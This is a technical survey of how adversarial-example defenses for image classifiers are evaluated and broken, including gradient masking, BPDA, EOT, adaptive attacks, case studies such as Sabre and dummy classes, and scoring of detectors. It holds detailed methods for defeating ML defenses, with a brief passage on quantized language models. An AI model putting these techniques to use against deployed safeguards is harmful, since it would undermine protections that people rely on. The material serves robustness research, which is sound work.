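Carlini and Wagner's later attack, which used the margin loss, succeeded against distilled networks on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. They also explained the most persuasive evidence in the original distillation paper, where attack success fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Raising the temperature had only made the old attack less effective. Under the stronger attack, the correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network was −0.05.

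The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is PGD with a single step of size ε, also fails on distilled networks because the gradients are zero. Dividing the logits by T should fix the zero gradients, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Borrowing gradients from another model

Papernot et al. named this problem gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) and demonstrated a general way around it. The attacker sends inputs to the defended model and trains a substitute network on the labels it returns. Because the substitute has ordinary gradients, the attacker can use it to compute adversarial examples, then submit them to the defended model. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on distilled digit classifiers, but examples from a substitute succeeded at all three distillation temperatures they tested.

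Adversarial training on small changes had the same weakness. When the defender trained on FGSM changes of up to 0.15 and the attacker used 0.3, the direct attack fooled the model on 10% of digits, while the borrowed examples fooled it on 39%. Training on changes of 0.3 closed the gap, lowering the rates to 0.9% and 1.3%.

Carlini and Wagner recommended routinely testing any defense with transferred examples that the model used to create them misclassifies with high confidence. Their attack has a setting, κ, for how far the target's logit must exceed all the others. Between two ordinary digit networks, nearly all examples transferred once κ reached about 20. Transfer to a distilled network reached 100% only at a κ of 40, so distillation made the attack somewhat harder, but not enough to matter. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could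 evade their defense and named gradient masking as the reason.

### Training that teaches a model to mask

Distillation broke gradients unintentionally, but the cause was visible in its design. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) found masking in models with no unusual parts. The cause was adversarial training with one-step attacks, which researchers used on ImageNet because multi-step attacks required too much computation.

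Training against a one-step attack lowers the loss on whatever examples that attack produces. A model can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending the loss surface close to each image so that the gradient there points in a poor direction and the attack produces weak examples. The second solution is apparently easier to reach.

The group tested an Inception v3 network trained this way on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with a perturbation limit of 16/256. The network looked robust to a white-box one-step attack, which raised its error rate only from 22.0% to 26.6%. Examples computed on a different, undefended network raised it to 36.3%. The group then used half of the allowed perturbation for a random step, to move away from the bent region before measuring the slope, and the other half for a single gradient step. This attack raised the error rate to 64.8%.

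| Attack | Undefended Inception v3, error | After one-step adversarial training, error |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Starting an attack with a gradient step worked better than starting with a random step on the undefended network, as expected, but worse on the trained network. Checking for zero gradients would not have revealed this, because the trained network's gradients were larger on average than the undefended network's. Adversarial examples produced using the trained network were also weaker against other models, which is evidence that training had weakened the attack itself and not just led the model to memorize the attack's results.

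To fix this, the group took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the model being trained cannot influence. The worst error under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, but multi-step white-box attacks still worked.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that results from a defense's design rather than being learned by the model. They distinguish three causes and give an attack for each.

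**Shattered gradients** come from steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a classifier rounds a pixel to one decimal place and labels it bright if the result is above 0.58. A pixel of 0.62 rounds to 0.6 and is labeled bright. Nearby values such as 0.61 and 0.63 also round to 0.6, so the derivative at 0.62 is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, runs the rounding step as it is but replaces it by a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If g is the awkward step, s the stand-in and L the loss of the classifier behind it, then

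$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

where J_s is the matrix of derivatives of s. Because rounding changes its input only slightly, the identity function is a good stand-in. J_s then drops out, and the attacker simply computes the gradient at the rounded picture and applies it to the original one.

In the example, following this gradient makes the pixel darker. With steps of 0.05 and a limit of 0.1, the first step reaches 0.57, which still rounds to 0.6. The second reaches 0.52, which rounds to 0.5 and crosses the threshold. If the attacker had deleted the rounding, 0.57 would have counted as a success because it is below 0.58, but the real defense would have rounded it back up to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues saw the same problem in practice when they used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, which was useless against one defense and many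 times less effective against another. BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Developers now commonly round model weights to low precision to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that these quantized networks can seem robust only because of the rounding, and that adversarial examples computed on a full-precision copy still fool them.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the defense then uses another. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages over many draws:

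$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,L(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x L(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

Here T is the distribution of random transformations and t₁ to t_k are k draws from it. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 0.2, but the randomness adds or subtracts 1, so the attacker sees either 1.2 or −0.8. A single draw has the wrong sign half the time, but averaging 100 draws reduces this to about 2%.

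**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as an inner loop that a defense runs for many steps to clean each picture. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Reparameterization avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the cleaning step g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then searches over z instead of over pictures. For instance, if the loop moves every point to the nearest point on a circle, the attacker can write the points on the circle as (cos z, sin z) and search over the angle z. The loop does not change points already on the circle, so the attacker only has to differentiate a sine and a cosine in its place.

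Defense-GAN is a real case. It replaces each digit with the closest picture that a generative network G can produce. The attacker minimizes

$$\lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between the two terms. This found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs for every picture, with a distortion 1.46 times what an undefended classifier needed. But the actual defense doesn't find the closest picture exactly. Its imperfect search moved these examples away from where the attacker had put them, and the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues had to fall back on BPDA, which worked on 45% of digits.

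### The ICLR 2018 case study

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined every defense accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This excluded two certified defenses and *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which claimed only black-box robustness. They also included a method for telling adversarial examples from normal images, though its designers had not proposed it as a defense. Seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients.

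| Defense | Dataset | Limit on the change | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (l2) | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | random | 0% |
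| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (l-infinity) | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (l2) | vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (l-infinity) | none | 15% |

The l2 limits in this table are normalized by the number of pixels. Defense-GAN is the partial break.

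Most of the designers had tried to attack their own defenses but stopped too early. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of the network's neurons, was tested with a single gradient step and a single random draw. A longer attack that averaged ten draws at each step broke it. Random resizing and padding kept 32.8% accuracy under the best attack its designers tried. They dismissed a stronger attack over more random patterns as "computationally impossible", but expectation over transformation (EOT) made it feasible and reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend's designers claimed 46% accuracy and ruled out an attack on the whole defense because of vanishing gradients and the computation required.

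Thermometer encoding writes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its reported accuracy under attack was 50% on its own and 80% when combined with adversarial training, which would have been a big improvement on the 47% of adversarial training alone. BPDA used a smooth ramp as a stand-in for each jump from zero to one and lowered the combination's accuracy to 30%. The encoding had therefore made adversarial training worse, probably because the attack used in training was too weak to make the model much more robust.

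Ordinary adversarial training held up. No attack that Athalye and colleagues tried pushed Mądry and colleagues' model below its claimed accuracy. The defense adds no rounding, randomness or inner loop when the model is in use, so PGD gets the gradient of the whole defense. Mądry and colleagues had also trained on multi-step attacks, which are harder to defeat with misleading gradients than single-step attacks. PGD fooled their model on about half of the pictures, which it could hardly have done with useless gradients. Cascade adversarial training also held up, but its claimed accuracy was much lower. Its designers had run a strong attack themselves and reported only 16% accuracy, at a limit where Mądry and colleagues' model keeps over 70%.

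### Five warning signs

A tester can suspect masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a gradient attack is working properly.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this is all FGSM results are good for.
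2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, and has the gradient as well. Thermometer encoding's own paper contained this sign. Examples from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change do not reach 100% success. Defense-GAN's designers let an attack change digits by any amount, and it fooled their strongest version less than 5% of the time.
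4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Random changes mostly cancel out, so if 100,000 random points near a picture include a success, a working gradient attack should have found one first.
5. A larger limit does not bring more success. Every change within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so success should rise, and clearly.

These checks still catch mistakes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that read marks on ballots. Even when an iterative attack using the cross-entropy loss could change each pixel over its whole range, one model classified 16% of the marks correctly. The paper attributed this to gradient masking and worked on the attack instead of reporting the model as robust.

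The signs also appear in models whose design gives no reason to suspect them. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The network had no rounding or randomness, and it had a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients flow. They trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, at a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, the combined model's accuracy was 91% on ordinary pictures and 88% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. Accuracy was 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks but 1% under its gradient-free Square Attack, an extreme case of the second sign. BPDA, with the identity function standing in for the front end, reduced accuracy to 0%, so BPDA is worth trying even on a fully differentiable defense.

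### Passing all five is not enough

If one of the signs appears, something is wrong with the attack. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of signs might not cover every case, but many researchers concluded that a defense showing none of them does not mask its gradients.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) supplied a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network, usually to its weights, and learns how much to add during adversarial training. The paper that introduced it reported that it passes all five checks. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise, attacked them using PGD with ten steps and five restarts, and then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EOT. They used a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with 25 noise draws per gradient, and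 a vision transformer (DeiT-S) on all 1,000 classes, with five draws per gradient.

| Network and limit | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

In all 16 combinations of network, limit and type of noise that they tried, the noise again seemed to help under plain PGD, but under EOT the network was less robust than one without noise. They relied on the original paper's claim that the defense passes the five checks and did not report rerunning them, but the result under EOT doesn't depend on whether it passes.

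This defense probably doesn't show the signs because its gradients are poor but not useless. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way on average, so attacks do better with more steps or a larger limit, and succeed with no limit. PGD beats the weaker attacks but still falls well short of the best one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) accordingly treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes metrics for it, whereas the usual tests mostly give a yes or no.

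Randomness can also hide a sign of masked gradients, which is that a black-box attack does much better than gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues built an ensemble of three front-end models on top of adversarially trained classifiers, and the ensemble picked one model at random for each input. Accuracy was 92.4% under gradient attacks, and adding the black-box Square Attack lowered it only to 90.8%, too small a drop to stand out. Adversarial examples computed without the front ends lowered accuracy to 18.2%.

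Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the list of checks, but concede that even this will not cover every case. Papers still rely on the original five. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which proposes a defense for spiking neural networks, uses them to conclude that its results do not involve gradient obfuscation. The conclusion may be right, but the five checks cannot establish it.

A more direct check is to run the attack on a problem known to have a solution. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) applied this kind of test to a classifier that combines noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. The tester replaces the model's last layer with one trained so that every picture has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack unchanged. An adequate attack should find an adversarial example for every picture,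 but this one found them for only 60%.

They also plotted the loss around an image along two perpendicular directions, one of which led to an adversarial example. The surface was covered in spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random draws. The defense's designers had pointed to its gradients as a good sign, because an attack aimed at "cat" produced cat-like features. AutoAttack had left the defense with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but attacks designed for this defense, using EOT and a smoother stand-in for the step that combined the layers' votes, reduced that to 11%.

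## Designing an attack for a particular defense

Zhang and colleagues broke the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" classifier with adaptive attacks designed specifically for that defense. Carlini and colleagues define an adaptive attacker as one who adapts to the specific details of a defense and tries to invalidate its designers' robustness claims. The attacker therefore starts after the designers have fixed every part of the defense.

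By this definition, an attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defense. Designers often use the term more loosely. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts AutoAttack among the "advanced adaptive attacks", although its four attacks are the same for every model. The designers of Sabre, a defense that filters its inputs, told Carlini that they took the term to mean running several standard attacks and keeping the best one for each input (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024).

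Copying an adaptive attack from an earlier paper is a subtler mistake. BPDA was adaptive against thermometer encoding because Athalye and colleagues chose a differentiable stand-in to suit that encoding. Running the same code on a different defense is only a static evaluation, which is useful as a sanity check but little more. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of reuse common and offer an informal "no free lunch" rule against it: for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it.

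### From a first reading to a working attack

Papers that break defenses usually describe only the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues also reported their guesses and failed attempts. In one of their shorter cases, which shows the whole procedure, the defense replaces cross-entropy with a new training loss.

1. Read the paper and the code to find out what happens to an input at test time. The paper contains a lot of theory, but classification is simple. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers, which is a point in space, and returns the class whose fixed center is closest.
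2. Guess why the original attacks might have failed. The designers had used standard attacks with cross-entropy, treating the negative distances as logits. Cross-entropy may work badly on a model trained with a different loss.
3. Test the guess cheaply. The largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200, which looked like defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant, the trick that had helped to break distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%.
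4. Find the part that carries the defense. Only the distances to the centers decide the label.
5. Write a loss whose optimum is a successful attack. The group chose the squared distance to the center of a wrong class. If it reaches zero, the classifier has to return that class.
6. Optimize the loss. With each wrong class as the target in turn, accuracy fell below 0.5% for changes of up to 0.031.
7. If the attack stalls, find out why, and go back to step 2 with a better guess.

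A tester who only copied the old attack would have stopped at step 3 and reported 18%.

The group kept every attack as close to plain gradient descent as it could and added complexity only when something simpler had failed, because a simple attack can fail for only a few reasons. If an attack with four loss terms fails, the tester has to investigate all four and the balance between them.

### Thirteen defenses, most of them already tested adaptively

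The 2020 study covers thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that each illustrated a distinct idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they included only one. They reported on every defense they picked, so the results did not affect which defenses were included. The sample is still too selective to give a failure rate.

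The group estimated that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, although three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit adaptive analysis. All thirteen defenses still turned out to be much weaker than reported, and most were no better than a model without the defense. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

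None of the attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues grouped their methods into six themes, and most of the defenses illustrate more than one.

| Theme | Defenses, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Find the components that matter and target those | 6 |
| Change the objective to make the attack easier, for example by aiming at one class at a time | 6 |
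| Make sure that a higher loss always means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Try different ways of optimizing the loss, including some without gradients | 5 |
| If the defense includes adversarial training, train on a strong adaptive attack | 3 |

### k-Winners-Take-All

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident, but k-Winners-Take-All was designed to mask them. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If a layer produces 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, and k is 1, the next layer receives 3.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture swaps the first two values, the next layer receives 0, 3.0 and 0 instead, and everything later in the network changes abruptly. The gradient describes the slope only up to the next such jump.

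The designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the defense alone, and 50.0% when they combined it with adversarial training. They used 20 to 40 attack steps without restarts, and also tried examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time and so can't usually refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

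The group first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the model's output along a random direction and saw it flip repeatedly, even though the plot covered input changes of at most 0.1% of the input range. So they ignored the local slope and estimated the average slope over a wider region. At each of 100 steps, the final attack averaged over 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255, for a total of about two million evaluations per picture. Accuracy fell to 0% for the defense alone and 0.16% for the combination.

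Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 40% accuracy at this limit, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all of its benefit. As with thermometer encoding, this probably happened because the attack used in training was too weak.

### A loss that can rise without any progress

Asymmetrical adversarial training was a much harder case. Its designers had written a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to survive their own attack too. The defense uses one detector per class, each trained to give high scores to genuine pictures of its class and low scores to attacked pictures of other classes. In one version, the detector with the highest score determines the label, and the defense rejects the picture if that score is too low.

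The designers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 2 for cat and 1 for dog. After some steps, it scores 5 for cat and 4 for dog. The loss has risen from 1 to 4, but the label is still "cat". An attack can use up its whole budget this way, even with a perfect optimizer.

Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class and maximized its score minus the highest other score. In the example, this difference is −1 before and after, so the attack gains nothing by raising both scores together. Once the target leads by a small margin, the attack raises the target's score to avoid rejection. They ran 100 steps against each wrong class. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

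In the other version, a separate classifier chooses the label, and only the detector for that label can reject the picture. The original attack raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was already highest, even if the classifier had chosen another class. The same kind of fix to the attack lowered the defense's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

### Dummy classes

An attack and a defense can also define an error differently. Wang and colleagues proposed a defense that adds a dummy class for each real one, so a CIFAR-10 model has twenty outputs instead of ten. Training teaches the model to favor the real classes for ordinary images and the dummy classes for attacked ones. If the model returns "dummy cat", a final step outside the network converts this to "cat". Compared with PGD-based adversarial training alone, the method achieved the rare result of raising both ordinary accuracy (from 82.92%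 to 88.81%) and accuracy under AutoAttack (from 46.74% to 58.61%).

Standard attacks try to make any other logit exceed the true one. A model with K real classes places the dummy twin of class y at position y + K, and raising that logit meets the standard objective without changing the final label. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote down the condition that an attack on this defense really has to meet:

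$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i > \max(z_y,\, z_{y+K})$$

Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 1 for dog, and an attack changes them to 4, 7 and 2. Dog's logit minus the higher of the two cat logits falls from −4 to −5, so the attack is further from succeeding. The usual margin, the highest other logit minus the true one, rises from −1 to 3 and wrongly suggests success because it treats dummy cat as a wrong class.

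DAWA raises the cross-entropy for the true class and for its dummy twin together:

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y+K), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

Here z̃ is the logits divided by the gap between the two largest, which avoids the rounding problems of large logits. The weight a makes the attack focus on whichever twin is ahead. With c = 2, a is 0.88 when cat leads by 1 and about 0.002 when dummy cat leads by 3. Switching almost abruptly between the twins worked less well, probably because the attack then pushes the picture back and forth between them.

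On the model with 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, DAWA did better than AutoAttack within three steps. The table gives results at 8/255 for the 1,000-step version of DAWA, which also targets specific wrong classes. MART and consistency training are variants of adversarial training.

| Dataset and training | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
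| CIFAR-10, PGD | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

The model with dummy classes scores lower than the one without them in every row. The first column is also only an upper bound, but a better attack would probably not close gaps this large, because AutoAttack's objective suits a model without dummy classes.

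### Sabre

Sabre shows why a tester should ask whether a well-known attack suits a defense before applying it. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%, and a leading security conference accepted the paper in 2024. Some of the results were impossible or very odd. Accuracy was about 93% at ε = 0.5, a limit that lets an attacker turn any picture plain gray. On spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under PGD. The designers explained that Sabre filters more strongly when it finds more noise.

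Carlini found the cause in the code. The designers had wrapped their filter in BPDA, which used the identity function as a stand-in on the backward pass. But the filter was already differentiable, so BPDA replaced a good gradient with a bad one. Removing the wrapper took one line. The designers then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each with another one-line change.

| Release | Problem | Change | Result |
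|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA hid a useful gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | The gradient of a new rounding step pointed away from adversarial examples | Add BPDA around the rounding | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 21% attack success on MNIST |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the attack, restore it for the test | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
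| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The second release kept most of its accuracy on MNIST, where it turned every pixel fully black or white, which erases most small changes to a digit. Earlier work had measured 13% attack success against that step alone, so the rest of Sabre seems to have added nothing. For the CIFAR-10 result, Carlini trained a model with the designers' code because they had not yet supplied one for that release.

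BPDA was the right choice for the second release but not the first, and a tester could only have known this by looking at how the filter worked.

### Knowing when to stop

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the designer has to show that no attack works. In 2019 they published guidelines based on flaws that had ruined real evaluations. Besides a precise threat model, adaptive attacks and the usual checks for masked gradients, they recommend that designers:

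- use attacks that differ in kind, since PGD and a close variant of it tend to fail together;
- remove the defensive components and check that the attack succeeds on what is left;
- look up the attacks that broke similar defenses, and compare results with the corrected accuracies of older defenses, not the original claims;
- try any new attack on a model that is known or built to be vulnerable;
- release the code and the exact trained model. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as they did attacking them.

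The guidelines come with a warning that they are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could meet all of them, and one of the strongest defenses known at the time, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not meet all of them.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the advice about vulnerable models into the kind of test that Zhang and colleagues later ran on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". For each picture, the tester plants an adversarial example and checks whether the original attack finds it:

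1. Draw 999 random points well inside the permitted range around the picture, and one point at a corner of that range.
2. Run all of them, and the picture itself, through every layer of the defended model except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that the corner point gets one label and everything else gets the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture. Scale its logits to match the original model's, so that any trouble with large logits remains.
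4. Run the original attack unchanged. The corner point is now a valid adversarial example, so a failure can only be the attack's fault.
5. Run a random search too. If it does about as well as the attack, the test is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% and applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses. Eleven evaluations failed, including those of two defenses that nobody had yet broken. For one of these two, the attack found only 4% of the planted examples. The group then discovered that part of the network that should have stayed fixed was changing during the attack. After they corrected this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found all the planted examples and reduced the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

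The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack tried to move each picture away from the model's predicted label instead of its true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because the rebuilt classifier makes no mistakes before the attack. In the other, the test was so easy that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Some attacks that broke a defense also failed the test, which suggests that stronger attacks exist. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement for an attack and doesn't show that the defense is robust.

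A designer might still complain that however many adaptive attacks they try, a critic can always tell them to try harder. Sabre's designers seem to have felt something like this, since they told Carlini that designing attacks on their own defense was outside the scope of their paper.

The complaint is right that no number of failed attacks can prove a defense robust. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a faulty proof by pointing to the bad line, without disproving the theorem. A critic should likewise name a specific flaw in the evaluation, such as a loss that can rise without the attack getting closer to succeeding, or a planted example that the attack missed. The designer can then fix it. Most of the flaws described here were easy to find. Writing down the condition for a wrong final label would have exposed the problem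 with dummy classes, and Sabre's own results showed that something was wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues also had to decide when to stop, because their attacks on asymmetrical adversarial training left 11% and 37% accuracy. They gave four reasons for thinking that accuracy couldn't be lowered much further. The defense was simple, with no obvious source of masked gradients. Maximizing a detector's score without limiting the change to the input produced recognizable pictures of its class, as happens with other robust models. The attacks were also simple, so a mistake in them was unlikely to go unnoticed. Finally, doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only another 1%.

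## Testing detectors of adversarial examples

A classifier trained with asymmetrical adversarial training can refuse to classify a picture. Many defenses rely on refusal alone. They leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which gives each input a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Detection looks easier than robust classification because a detector only has to recognize that something is wrong with an input, not recover the right label. This section covers detectors that check one picture at a time, not those that examine a user's whole sequence of queries or the filters that check text for language models.

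### Scoring a detector

An attack succeeds when the classifier misclassifies the picture and the detector doesn't flag it. A detector that flags everything would stop every attack, so the tester first sets the threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate, the share of clean pictures flagged, say 5%. The tester then reports the share of attacked pictures that are misclassified and not flagged.

Many papers report a detection rate on standard attacks instead. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 clean pictures. A tester attacks 1,000 pictures twice, first with ordinary PGD against the classifier and then with an attack on the classifier and detector together. The counts are invented:

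| Outcome | PGD on the classifier | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified and flagged | 990 | 20 |
| Misclassified and not flagged | 10 | 960 |
| Still classified correctly | 0 | 20 |

A paper that covered only the first attack would report a 99% detection rate, although the detector does almost nothing against an attacker who knows about it.

Another common score is the AUC, the probability that a random attacked picture gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag half of all clean pictures, so a detector with a respectable AUC can still detect attacks poorly at a usable threshold. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting at least the share of attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

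Some tests don't measure false positives. AmI, a detector for face recognition from 2018, strengthens the neurons linked to features such as eyes and noses and flags a picture if this changes the predicted identity. Its original test set contained only adversarial examples. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) could match the published detection rates only by retuning one setting for different attacks. They then ran AmI on 6,705 pictures from Carlini and Wagner's attack, of which the face recognizer still classified 5,385 correctly. With the setting at a value that caught every misclassified picture, AmI also flagged 4,948 of the correctly classified ones, or 92%.

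### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A **zero-knowledge** attacker attacks the classifier and doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A **perfect-knowledge** attacker has the detector and its weights.
- A **limited-knowledge** attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has to train a substitute on other data.

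The limited-knowledge test is informative only if the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. Otherwise, its result can be inferred from the other two tests.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger ones, but also flagged 28% of clean pictures.

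The perfect-knowledge attacker needs one function that covers both models. For a classifier with K classes and logits zᵢ, and a detector whose output D is positive when it flags the input, Carlini and Wagner defined

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & i \le K \\ (D(x)+1)\,\max_j z_j(x) & i = K+1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the logits are 8 for cat and 5 for dog, and the detector's output D is 0.5. The extra output is 1.5 × 8 = 12, the highest of the three, so G flags the input. An ordinary targeted attack on G aimed at "dog" has to raise the dog logit above both the cat logit and the extra output. If the highest logit is positive, the attack succeeds only when the classifier labels the input "dog" and D is negative, so it fools both the classifier and the detector.

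The extra output is on the same scale as the logits because the attack minimizes the size of the change plus a constant times the loss, and no constant balances the two if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude.

The table shows results for four of the detectors. The last two columns give the average l2 change the attacker needed without and with the detector.

| Detector | Dataset | Zero-knowledge attacks caught | Change, no detector | Change, with detector |
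|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the picture | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

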